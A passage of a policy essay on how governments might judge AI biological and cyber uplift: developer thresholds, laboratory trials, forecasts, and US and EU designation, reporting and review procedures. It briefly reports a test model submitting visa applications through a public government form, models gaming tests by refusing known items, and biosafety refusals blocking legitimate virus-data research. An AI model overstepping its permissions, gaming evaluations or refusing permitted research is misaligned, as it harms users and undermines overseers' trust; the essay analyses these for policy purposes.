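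The definition also has to account for what remains hard without AI. Suppose a route has five steps, each with an even chance of success, so that about 3% of attempts succeed. If AI makes one step certain, still only about 6% succeed, because the other four stop most attempts. If AI instead raises the chance of success at every step to 80%, about 33% succeed. A large gain on one step can therefore matter less than a moderate gain on all of them. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a sceptical review of the early research, argues more generally that access to biological knowledge is only one part of the process.

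Under one possible test, a capability would be material if it at least doubled a stated group's chance of completing a route compared with the same people using non-AI sources, if a success could kill 100,000 people or more, and if no remaining step would stop nearly everyone in the group. The test would also need a minimum success rate, since doubling a one-in-a-million chance changes very little. Each number is debatable, but stating the numbers is better than using an adjective that leaves the threshold unclear.

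### Where developers have drawn the line

AI companies already make their own version of this finding. Their safety frameworks set thresholds at which a model needs further assessment or stronger safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) compares the thresholds of six member companies. The Forum finds that they share a core criterion of whether a model significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with other available resources.

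The companies mostly chose capability thresholds over the alternatives. A compute threshold, which is based on the processing power used to train a model, is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger. A risk threshold, which is based on an unacceptable probability or severity of harm, is closest to what a government cares about, but the Forum considers it hard to apply reliably because the estimates are so uncertain. Capability is a better guide to danger than compute and easier to assess than risk, which is another reason to base a government finding on it.

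The agreement weakens in the details. The table shows the main threshold for help to people without advanced expertise at each company, as the frameworks stood in May 2025. ("CBRN" is chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.)

| Company | Who gets the help | How much help | Compared with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | Someone who is not a subject expert | "Material uplift" that lets them reliably produce and deploy a CBRN weapon | Other publicly available research or tools |
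| Anthropic | People with a basic science or engineering background, funding and up to a year | Ability to "significantly assist" in obtaining, producing or deploying CBRN weapons | Online resources of 2023 |
| Google DeepMind | An actor with few resources | Significant assistance that substantially increases the ability to cause mass casualties | No baseline in the Forum's summary |
| Meta | Small cells with low or moderate skill | Enough capability to succeed at complex chemical and biological work | Research and tools currently available |
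| Microsoft | A medium-skilled actor, such as someone with a science degree | "Meaningful uplift" in developing and delivering a known CBRN threat | No baseline in the Forum's summary |
| OpenAI | A "novice" with a basic relevant technical background | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats | Tools available in 2021 |

No company gives a number for "significant", "meaningful" or "material". The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that developers therefore have to use their own judgement and that the results are hard to compare across companies. The vagueness is understandable in a voluntary document, because the company applying the standard also bears the cost of meeting it and can revise it. The same vagueness in a government finding would leave the developer unsure what it had to disprove and give a court little to review.

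The choice of baseline can also change the answer. Suppose that 4% of novices could complete a task with the tools of 2021, that 6% could with today's internet, and that 9% can with a new model. The model more than doubles the success rate on the older baseline but raises it by only half on the current one. According to the Forum, a moving baseline may make every new model look like a small step while the total danger grows, and a fixed one eventually goes out of date. For a finding about a threat to the population, the fixed baseline seems better, because the government needs to know how far the danger has risen since it last prepared. A moving baseline is better for judging what one company's release adds.

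Several companies also have higher thresholds for help to experts. Anthropic's covered substantial help to moderately resourced state programmes, and OpenAI's "critical" level included a model that could carry out the full engineering or synthesis of a biological threat without human intervention. These thresholds correspond roughly to the ceiling of harm. They would be much harder to test because few experts are available and the most informative experiments would be dangerous.

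According to the Forum, when a model crosses a threshold, the developer should use that result mainly to decide on further assessment or safeguards, not to conclude that an attack is likely, because information alone may not overcome obstacles such as access to a laboratory. The brief recommends combining evidence on whether the model can generate ideas for a threat, help acquire materials, troubleshoot protocols, assist with release, or do biological research on its own. It adds that nobody yet knows which combination is enough.

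### Evidence from biology

Early studies mostly tested planning on paper. In a RAND exercise described in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, 45 people with varying expertise planned a biological attack, and the groups with a chatbot and the internet did not score significantly higher than those with the internet alone. An OpenAI evaluation with 100 participants found at most a mild and statistically non-significant gain from GPT-4, according to Chan and colleagues. Both studies used models that are now far behind the frontier, so they are useful today mainly as a reminder that impressive answers don't automatically make better plans.

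Results on digital tasks have become much stronger. In a 2026 study reported by Chan and colleagues, novices with AI assistance were 4.16 times more accurate on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks than novices with only the internet. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical problems in virus laboratories, the leading model scored 43.8%, compared with 22.1% for virologists answering questions in their own specialities. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI systems, reports that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of experts on such questions.

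SecureBio tracks the trend with its Bio Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on several tests into a single score. The tests range from helping to troubleshoot laboratory work to writing code that operates laboratory machines. Scores have risen clearly over successive generations of models. A government could sensibly open an assessment when the index jumps.

Basing the finding itself on the index would be a mistake. SecureBio notes that some newer models score below older ones in the same family because their safeguards refuse risky questions. A refusal lowers the score even if the model has the capability, so the index mixes capability with safeguards, which a government would want to measure separately. A single score also doesn't show which tasks a model can do, so it can understate the danger. Ackerman and colleagues give the example of a model that fails 75% of the questions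 in a test but answers the 25% that together provide fairly complete instructions for one weapons-related task.

The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues examined whether a novice with a chatbot can actually do the work, which written tests leave open. Active Site, the non-profit that organised the trial, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI. The other 77 could also use frontier models, with the safety classifiers (programs that detect and block dangerous requests) switched off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups had 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory to attempt five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked with a virus not known to cause disease. Nobody taught them the methods, and they had to choose their own materials from an inventory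 that included irrelevant ones.

The main measure was completion of three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people in the AI group succeeded (5.2%), against five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. AI did appear to help with growing cells. In the AI group 68.8% succeeded at this task, against 55.3% of the internet group, and those who succeeded with AI did so about six days sooner. The AI group also generally got further through the procedures and was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

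Assembling DNA was harder for the AI group because the models often suggested wrong sequences and materials, and novices could not easily spot the errors. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. People who used the models more did not do better at growing cells, which counts against the simple view that more AI use means more uplift.

Hong and colleagues pooled the results statistically to estimate the effect of AI on a typical task. Their best estimate was a 1.42-fold improvement in success, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with anything from AI reducing success by about a quarter to AI more than doubling it. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, having seen how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison.

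The trial would not have justified a finding that the models of mid-2025 let novices make viruses, but it was also too small to rule that out. The researchers chose the number of participants expecting 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to succeed. Because so few did, they calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds on the core tasks. A standard calculation suggests that a trial would need about 430 people in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10%. That is more than five times as many participants as in the largest trial of this kind to date, and the models would have changed before the results came out.

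The conditions also made the work easier than a real attempt in some ways and harder in others. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not need to obtain materials. But they could study only during sessions, had eight weeks, and received just four hours of training in how to use the models, limits that a determined person would not accept. Hong and colleagues advise against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case, and they argue that policy should not rest on a fixed judgment about current models.

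As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with newer models. Debate has shifted to how much the physical obstacles matter. According to a later analysis described by Chan and colleagues, researchers overstate the difficulty of hands-on skills, and current frontier models can accurately guide a user through recovering live poliovirus. Accurate guidance is a more serious capability than the models in the trial had, since they made mistakes with DNA sequences. But it does not establish that a novice could follow the guidance, because the trial's participants also struggled to recognise errors and ask useful follow-up questions.

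Novices may be the wrong people to test. The same review suggests that users with basic university training in biology could gain more than novices, because they can ask better questions and judge the answers. If so, a dangerous level of uplift would appear among them first. No large controlled trial seems to have measured this group's uplift in a laboratory.

Automation could also remove the need for manual laboratory skill. Chan and colleagues report experiments in which scripts written by an OpenAI model directed a robot to assemble DNA correctly. OpenAI has also worked with the biosecurity start-up Red Queen Bio on tests in which a model proposes laboratory experiments, analyses the results and revises its ideas. These tests measure the model's contribution to research, so they are more relevant to the maximum harm it could enable than to how much it could help novices. For now, the need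 for manual skill remains a substantial obstacle. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) describes progress in laboratory automation as continuing but not yet transformative. A government relying on that obstacle would need to reassess it regularly, because cheaper robots could make even an unchanged model more dangerous.

### What forecasters make of the evidence

None of these experiments measures the probability of an epidemic, so researchers have asked experts to estimate it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters on the risk that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert estimated the risk at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test.

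Most participants did not expect AI to reach that level until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio found that o3 had reached it by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' answers implied that the risk was already five times their baseline.

A later survey gives a reason for caution, because it suggests that people attach more importance to a high test score when they imagine it than after it has happened. By the time of the survey, o3 had long since matched the virologists. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues questioned 77 people (30 forecasters with strong records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists) while the Active Site trial was running or awaiting results. The respondents' median estimate for 2028 was again 0.3%, even though the question now also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The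 two panels were different, though, and some members may not have known about o3.

The same forecasters had also expected far too many novices to succeed. Their median predictions were 12% with the internet and 27% with AI, and the virologists' predictions were furthest from the actual results. After learning the outcome, 65 of the forecasters answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

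Parry and colleagues then asked forecasters what the risk would be if 25% of the AI group in a future trial succeeded and only 5% of the internet group did. The median estimate rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. A fivefold uplift in the laboratory therefore roughly doubled the estimated risk, presumably because most of what prevents an epidemic lies outside the laboratory. Such estimates help define "material" because officials can use them to agree before a trial what each result would imply, but they are too uncertain to establish a threat on their own. In the first survey round, the middle half of the forecasts ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200.

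### Why cyber capabilities are easier to establish

In a cyberattack, the model can do the harmful act itself by finding a flaw in a program, writing code to exploit it and operating inside the target's network. In its essay, SecureBio contrasts this with biology, where a person still has to obtain materials and carry out physical work. It expects biological danger to emerge gradually as models provide more uplift, with no single clear line.

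Testing is correspondingly simpler. Evaluators can build a copy of a company's network, give a model access to one machine and record how far it gets. The UK AI Security Institute runs simulated attacks of this kind on frontier models. The copy can run the same software as a real network, and evaluators can repeat the attack many times, with and without safeguards, at little risk to anyone. The equivalent biological test would involve producing and releasing a pathogen, which no ethical researcher could do, so biologists have to use harmless substitutes and infer the rest.

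A successful simulation could therefore justify a finding that a model can attack a network of a given kind without expert help. It would be weaker evidence of how much damage would follow. A simulated network may have no staff watching for intruders, and a real hospital may have backups that limit the harm. Defenders can also use the same capability to find and repair flaws before attackers reach them. Anthropic gave selected companies and government agencies early access to Mythos, a model with strong cyber capabilities, for this purpose. Officials could establish a cyber capability more easily than a biological one, but they would still have to judge whether it is material.

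This difference could distort priorities. If the government requires a direct demonstration, it will designate cyber capabilities early and biological ones perhaps only after an attack. A fairer standard would require the best evidence that each field can safely produce. In biology, that might mean strong results on tests of a complete route, errors rare enough for a novice to cope with, and at least one controlled study with people from the group named in the finding.

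### A false alarm or a late finding

How much evidence is needed also depends on how much harm a wrong decision would do. The Fable episode shows that a hurried decision can do harm whether or not the concern behind it is justified. According to SecureBio, the Commerce Department reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals from the model, and the company withdrew it worldwide. The department later lifted its restrictions, but users had lost access in the meantime.

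Safeguards can also obstruct ordinary public health research, though this is less visible. *Deterministic access to global viral sequence data enables robust agentic scientific discovery* (2026) tested how well AI agents retrieve virus sequences from public databases, an early step in tracking variants and choosing vaccine targets. Biosafety restrictions, meant to keep dangerous knowledge from attackers, prevented the researchers from evaluating Anthropic models newer than Claude Sonnet 4.

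A late finding could cost far more. If GovAI's estimate of $100 billion a year in expected harm is right, and a determination came 27 months after the first clear warning, as it did for anthrax, the delay would cost about $225 billion. This figure only shows the scale, because it assumes too generously that the government could have removed the danger at once.

Comparing the costs of the two errors gives a rough standard of proof. If unnecessary action would waste $5 billion (an invented figure) and a year's delay in responding to a real threat would cost $100 billion, the government should act when it thinks the threat is more than about 5% likely to be real. With the lower toll of 850 deaths a year, and the same value for each death, the delay would cost about $7 billion and the threshold would rise to about 40%. Most of the disagreement about how much proof to demand comes from disagreement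 about how bad an epidemic would be.

The harm from a false alarm also depends on what a finding triggers. A mistaken determination under BioShield costs little until HHS signs a contract. Some safeguards would be worth having even if AI added nothing to the threat, because DNA screening also catches attackers who never use a chatbot. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert put the annual risk at 1.25% if AI let half of non-experts synthesise influenza, and at 0.4% if governments and companies also adopted strong safeguards. These safeguards included mandatory screening of DNA orders, protection against users who try to get round a model's refusals, and a requirement that frontier models remain closed. Requiring closed models would do a lot of harm if the alarm were false, and it would do little about open-weight models that people had already downloaded.

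It would make sense to require more evidence for a finding that restricts access to models than for one that releases money. Strong test results and a plausible route to harm could be enough to start paying for screening. Restricting a model should require evidence that people can use the capability outside a written test, unless the potential harm is so severe that waiting for a trial would be reckless.

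## Who would decide, and how a decision could be challenged or withdrawn

In biodefence, the Department of Homeland Security judges whether the evidence of a threat is strong enough, and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) decides what to buy. No government has settled on a similar division of roles for AI, but three existing procedures single out AI models for special treatment. In the United States, a June 2026 executive order creates a class of "covered frontier models", whose threshold the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, sets. Ten days after President Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department restricted two named models under export controls. The European Union's AI Act has a class of general-purpose models "with systemic risk".

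| | NSA label | Commerce restriction | EU designation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who decides | Director of the NSA, after consulting other officials | Commerce Department | European Commission |
| Test | Classified benchmark of cyber capabilities | Risk of the model reaching the wrong users; no published threshold | General capability, presumed above a set amount of training compute, or criteria such as size and reach |
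| Consequence | A request for early access, which the developer can refuse | A licence requirement covering all foreign nationals | Duties to test the model, reduce risks, report incidents and keep it secure |
| Appeal | None in the order | Appeal inside the department; very little court review | Rebuttal, reassessment after six months, and the EU courts |

### A label with a secret threshold

Section 3 of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409, Federal Register, 2026) gave the Treasury, the Defense Department (acting through the NSA) and Homeland Security (acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA) 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. They also had to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The NSA's director makes that determination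 after consulting the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser, CISA and others.

The wording leaves some doubt about what the director determines. On a literal reading, the director determines the threshold, and under a later clause "the Federal Government" works out with a developer whether a particular model meets it.

Designation has light consequences. A developer can join a voluntary framework, ask the government whether a model qualifies, and give it access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", which the developer and government choose together. The order disclaims any mandatory licence or preclearance, and its closing provisions give nobody a right to enforce it in court. It also covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could guide a novice through making a biological virus would fall outside the definition if its hacking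 abilities were weak.

Breaking Defense (2026) noted that a company can decline the voluntary framework but cannot opt out of the NSA's oversight, since the agency will run its benchmark regardless. But the NSA cannot easily test an unreleased model without the developer's help, so it could label an uncooperative company's model only after release, when early access is no longer possible. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists refusal by major developers, narrow criteria and too short a review as possible gaps in coverage.

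A policy memo in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* objects to the concentration of authority. It interprets the order as giving the NSA's director the final decision on individual models, so that the same official helps set the standard and then applies it. Nobody outside could catch a mistake. A wrong designation would delay a product for no security benefit, and a missed one would allow a dangerous model to be released without safeguards. Developers might also see little point in volunteering for a test whose content and consistency they cannot check.

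The proposed remedy is to have Federally Funded Research and Development Centers do the testing. These are non-profit or university-run institutes, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, that work mainly for the government. A centre would test the model against the classified benchmark and report that the model exceeds the threshold, that it does not, or that the result is undetermined. The NSA's director would still decide. The government already approves cloud services this way. Outside assessors write the security report, and an agency official accepts or rejects the risk. The memo estimates that the testing would cost $30–75 million in the first year and $20–50 million a year afterwards.

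This would protect the process from developers' influence better than from the government's. The centres do not depend on AI companies for money, but they are sponsored by the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. The memo also includes no appeal process. Its other recommendation, to publish criteria for trusted partners, would probably affect companies more, because early access to a powerful model is a commercial advantage and the government now helps choose who gets it.

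The administration completed the framework by the August deadline but did not publish it. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that officials would not say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. No public list of covered frontier models appears to exist, so outsiders cannot tell how many models, if any, the NSA has labelled.

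### The Commerce Department's letter

On 12 June, before the framework existed, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals (Cybersecurity News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to DW. US law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as a "deemed export" to that person's home country, so an export rule could apply in the company's own offices.

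The executive order had said that its section on frontier models created no licensing requirement, but this disclaimer applied only to that section. Commerce imposed a requirement under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the department require a licence for a particular item or user. The legal basis was open to argument because most customers use these models over the internet without receiving a copy, and the bureau had earlier advised that remote use of software was generally not an export.

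Anthropic objected mainly to the procedure. In a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), the company agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". In the negotiations that followed, co-founder Tom Brown met Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, and officials told the company that they would lift the restrictions once it had addressed their security concerns, Fortune (2026) reported from people familiar with the talks. Anthropic, last valued at over $900 billion, had filed confidentially to go public a few weeks earlier, so it had good reason to prefer a quick settlement to a lawsuit.

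Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. His announcement, reproduced in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, cited the bureau's evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the two models. Diversion, the usual concern of export control, means that a product reaches someone who should not have it. Lutnick also wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026). Alignment with US interests is a much vaguer test than diversion risk. No public document explains what the company changed, so the next developer has to guess what would satisfy the department.

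The administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with officials approving access customer by customer, according to Stan (2026), *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*. The request was not based on any designation, but OpenAI had just seen the Commerce Department restrict a competitor's models and may not have felt free to refuse.

### Designation in the European Union

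The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets out the most complete procedure of the three. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. A model is presumed to have them when its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The Commission can also designate a model below that figure, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts.

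The Commission bases such a decision on the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, the compute, the kinds of input and output, benchmark results, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. The criteria also cover the model's reach, and the Act presumes a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model.

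Under Article 52, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the compute threshold or it learns that the model will. With the notification, the developer can argue that its model is an exception and presents no systemic risk, and the Commission can accept or reject the argument. The Commission must publish a list of models classed as presenting systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets.

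A developer whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months. The request must give objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission keeps the designation, the developer can ask again six months later. The developer also normally has two months to ask the EU's General Court to annul the decision.

The designation brings regulatory duties under Article 55. The developer must evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests, and assess and reduce systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents to the authorities and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against intrusion. The Commission can impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The designation does not lead to any public purchase.

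The procedure is fairer than either American one, but the Act designates models for being powerful or widely used rather than for posing a particular hazard. The developer then has to find out whether its model could help with a weapon or a cyberattack, so duties can begin before anyone has demonstrated a danger. The designation is also a poor basis for deciding which safeguards to buy, since the list does not show what any model on it could be used for.

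The definition of high-impact capabilities also becomes a problem as the best models improve, because it compares each model with the most advanced ones. A developer could truthfully argue that its old model no longer matches them, even though the model is still just as useful to an attacker. A finding based on a fixed level of hazardous capability would avoid this problem.

### New powers proposed since the summer

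Several proposals in Congress would give the US government clearer power to act. The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), from July, would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems, and would let Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a reported incident. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes penalties of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million to train. If an operator offers a system to others, the system must also have earned the operator at least $500 million in the previous year to be covered. If each new model counts as a separate system, a dangerous one could be exempt for its first year on the market.

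In September, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI firms, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. By early December there were three further proposals, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before any release of an advanced model, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford say would formalise what the Trump administration already does. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and has no binding federal safety standards.

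The SAFE AI Act goes furthest of the three proposals and is the only bipartisan one. It is a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House. Government evaluators inside AI companies would test models before the companies used them, even internally. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. Officials would therefore have the power to stop a model well before they had the standards and tests to justify using that power, the same order of events as in June 2026.

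The White House has relied mainly on voluntary commitments. The leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump in September. On 3 December they agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). In October, Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, and gave it 120 days to recommend what the federal government's role should be, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). Its report is due around the start of February 2027.

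As of early December 2026, none of the bills has become law. Democrats will control both chambers from January, but Crowell & Moring expects divided government to make the scope and timing of any legislation uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). The bills, as described so far, place duties on developers, and none appears to link a finding to funding for safeguards.

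### How a capability would reach the decider

Officials can designate a capability as a threat only after someone has noticed it. AI companies usually notice new capabilities first, often months before release, and they have commercial reasons not to disclose them. In 2024, researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, proposed a coordinated disclosure system to address this. It borrows from cybersecurity, where a person who finds a flaw in a program reports it privately so that the maker can fix it before attackers learn of it.

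In the AI version, developers, outside testers and government evaluators would report dangerous capabilities to a single government coordinator. The coordinator would check each report and pass it to the agencies able to respond, such as CISA if a model can attack computer networks or HHS if it can help someone work with a pathogen. Those agencies would work with the developer on defences, ideally before release. The scheme fits a threat determination better than most of the reporting rules now under discussion because a capability can be reported before it causes an incident.

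The Kill Switch bill would require companies to report incidents to Homeland Security within 15 days. According to Broadband Breakfast, however, its definition of an incident excludes events during structured testing and covers only systems offered to third parties. The breach at Hugging Face, an AI platform, prompted public concern just before the bill appeared. That breach began during an OpenAI evaluation of an unreleased model, so a similar one might not have to be reported. A test in which a model unexpectedly took over a simulated power station would not have to be reported either.

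The Super Intelligence Force took a firmer line in October, when it declared that reporting and fixing security incidents was a national security duty, not a voluntary step. However, UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* found no mention of how the government would check compliance or punish failure. In one incident that Anthropic disclosed, a test model had submitted 20 visa applications through a public State Department form, but officials processed none of them. Reports of minor incidents like this are still useful because they can give a coordinator early warning of a disaster.

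A fusion centre would be a more ambitious version of the coordinator. The United States built such centres after 2001 so that police and intelligence staff could combine what they knew about terrorism. An AI threat fusion centre would combine company test results with intelligence about groups seeking weapons, because a company knows what its model can do but can only guess how many people would try to misuse it.

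The Congressional Research Service warns that federal systems holding large amounts of sensitive model details would attract malicious actors. A sensible coordinator would therefore collect test results and descriptions of capabilities but leave the models' parameters with the companies. It would also need written procedures setting out who acts on a report, how fast, and when it goes to the official who can make a finding. Without them, a serious report could go unaddressed while agencies argue over which of them is responsible.

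### Separating the tester from the decider

People who agree on a test result can still disagree about what to do, and separating the tester from the decision-maker makes that disagreement visible. If CAISI reports that a model falls below the threshold and a Secretary restricts it anyway, Congress or a court can ask why. An office that both tests and decides can adjust the result to suit the decision, perhaps without anyone intending to.

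CAISI, which the administration recently renamed CAISSI to include "superintelligence", is currently a weak candidate for the role. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office (published by América TeVé as *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*). Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress CAISI's findings, while others think that being closer to the President could bring it more attention and money. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has no permanent director. In August, members of Congress began asking why it had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on the safety of some AI systems.

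Of the new bills, SAFE would have the government test models directly, while MONITOR and FRONTIER would rely on independent verification organisations. Private testers can hire faster and pay more than an agency can, but a tester that depends on developers for business has a reason to please them. Government testers don't depend on developers for business, but they answer to a minister and so could face political pressure.

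The tester's location probably matters less than a rule that the tester must complete a signed report before the decider acts, and that Congress must receive the report and any dissent with the decision. This rule would cost almost nothing and would also cover decisions not to designate a model, which are harder to scrutinise because nothing visible happens.

### How much to keep secret

There are good reasons to keep the tests secret. A developer that knew the questions could train a model to fail or refuse those particular questions while leaving the capability intact. Published tasks could also show attackers where a model is most useful to them.

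The order makes the threshold secret as well as the questions. Developers receive results only "as appropriate". Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, concludes that companies have limited ability to challenge a designation, because the record is classified and the order defines no standard. IAPS also identified the definition of a covered frontier model as a consequential question that the order left unanswered. Another law firm, Ropes & Gray (2026), stresses that the final determination belongs to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology. An intelligence agency is well placed to judge how an adversary would use a model, but it has little experience explaining its decisions to the companies they affect.

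A government could publish the threshold and keep the test items classified. The threshold might be, for example, that a model can take over a simulated corporate network without expert help in at least half of its attempts. Attackers would learn very little from this description, but developers could build their own tests around it, and a court could compare it with the evidence. Company staff with security clearances could see the detailed results and point out errors, such as a test that accidentally gave the model a password.

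### Political pressure in both directions

A government that can restrict a company's main product can use that power to punish the company. In Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that the government's role in choosing trusted partners could open the way to "potential weaponization" against firms in conflict with the administration. His warning is worth taking seriously because, as the same article reports, the Defense Department had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which barred defence contractors from using its technology. Anthropic sued to overturn the label, and the case was unresolved when Trump signed the order in June.

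None of this proves that the Commerce restrictions were retaliation. The department had a plausible security concern, and the administration also asked OpenAI, which was not in the same dispute, to hold back a model. But because Commerce published neither a threshold nor a test result, outsiders cannot rule out retaliation. Publishing its reasons would have protected the government's reputation as well as the company.

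Pressure can also work against a designation that the evidence supports. The Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that Trump sees the industry as critical for global competition and the stock market, and has encouraged "self-policing". A finding that a leading model threatens the population would embarrass an administration that holds this view, and share prices might fall on the day it was announced.

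Foreign testers provide a partial check because they do not answer to the same politicians. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their models from British testers until it had taken steps to secure US systems, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). This is understandable, since a model that finds software flaws could find them in American systems, but for a time fewer people outside the administration would know what the newest models can do.

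No procedure can remove politics from a decision of this size. Requiring two departments to agree would make misuse harder, but it would also slow an emergency response and let either one block a finding it disliked. BioShield's arrangement is a reasonable compromise because Homeland Security must consult HHS but does not need its consent. For AI, whoever makes the decision could be required to publish an explanation within a fixed time whenever it is stricter or more lenient than the tester's conclusion.

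### Court review and expiry dates

The right amount of court review depends on what a finding does. Hardly anyone has a reason to sue over a finding that only allows the government to spend money on DNA screening, but when a finding takes a product off the market, the developer and its customers can lose a great deal within days. A single procedure for both would either burden the spending decision with lawsuits or leave the restriction without proper review.

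Existing US law provides the least review for the harshest measure, export controls. The Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute companies normally use to challenge a federal agency. A company can still claim that the government violated the Constitution or exceeded its legal powers. Export rules also give it 45 days to appeal to the head of the Commerce Department bureau that administers them. Commerce lifted its restrictions on Anthropic 18 days after imposing them.

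The NSA's label would be hard to challenge for a different reason. Courts generally review an agency's action only if it has legal consequences, and the label leads only to a request. A developer could lose customers or investors because of the label and still be unable to get a court to review it.

In an emergency, the government could impose a restriction first and justify it soon afterwards. The developer would comply, receive written reasons within a few days, and get a court hearing within perhaps two weeks. The judge could examine classified evidence in private, with a security-cleared lawyer present for the company. American judges usually defer to the executive on national security, so they would probably overturn few restrictions. But officials would still have to assemble their evidence before the hearing, which would discourage orders based on rumour.

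Daily fines make a quick review more important. Under the Kill Switch bill, a company that defied an emergency order for 18 days could owe up to $360 million. Most firms would therefore obey even an order they thought unlawful, and a review that took a year would come too late to help them.

Expiry dates would provide a second protection, which would not depend on anyone going to court. A restriction on a named model could lapse after 30 days unless the decider renewed it with new evidence. Thirty days is long enough to test a repaired safeguard. The decider would also have to reconsider whether the restriction still achieves anything, because a competitor may have released an open-weight model with the same capability in the meantime.

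The finding about the capability should last longer, because fixing one company's safeguards does not remove the capability from other models. Firms developing safeguards also need a buyer they can rely on for years, so reviewing the finding every year or two would be better than letting it expire automatically.

Whoever decides on a restriction should state at the start what would end it, however long it is due to last. Only the government can judge whether a condition such as "once the security concerns have been addressed" has been met. A company could work towards a more exact condition, such as a safeguard that outside testers fail to bypass in 500 hours of attempts, and could show when it had met it.

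## From a threat to a safeguard requirement

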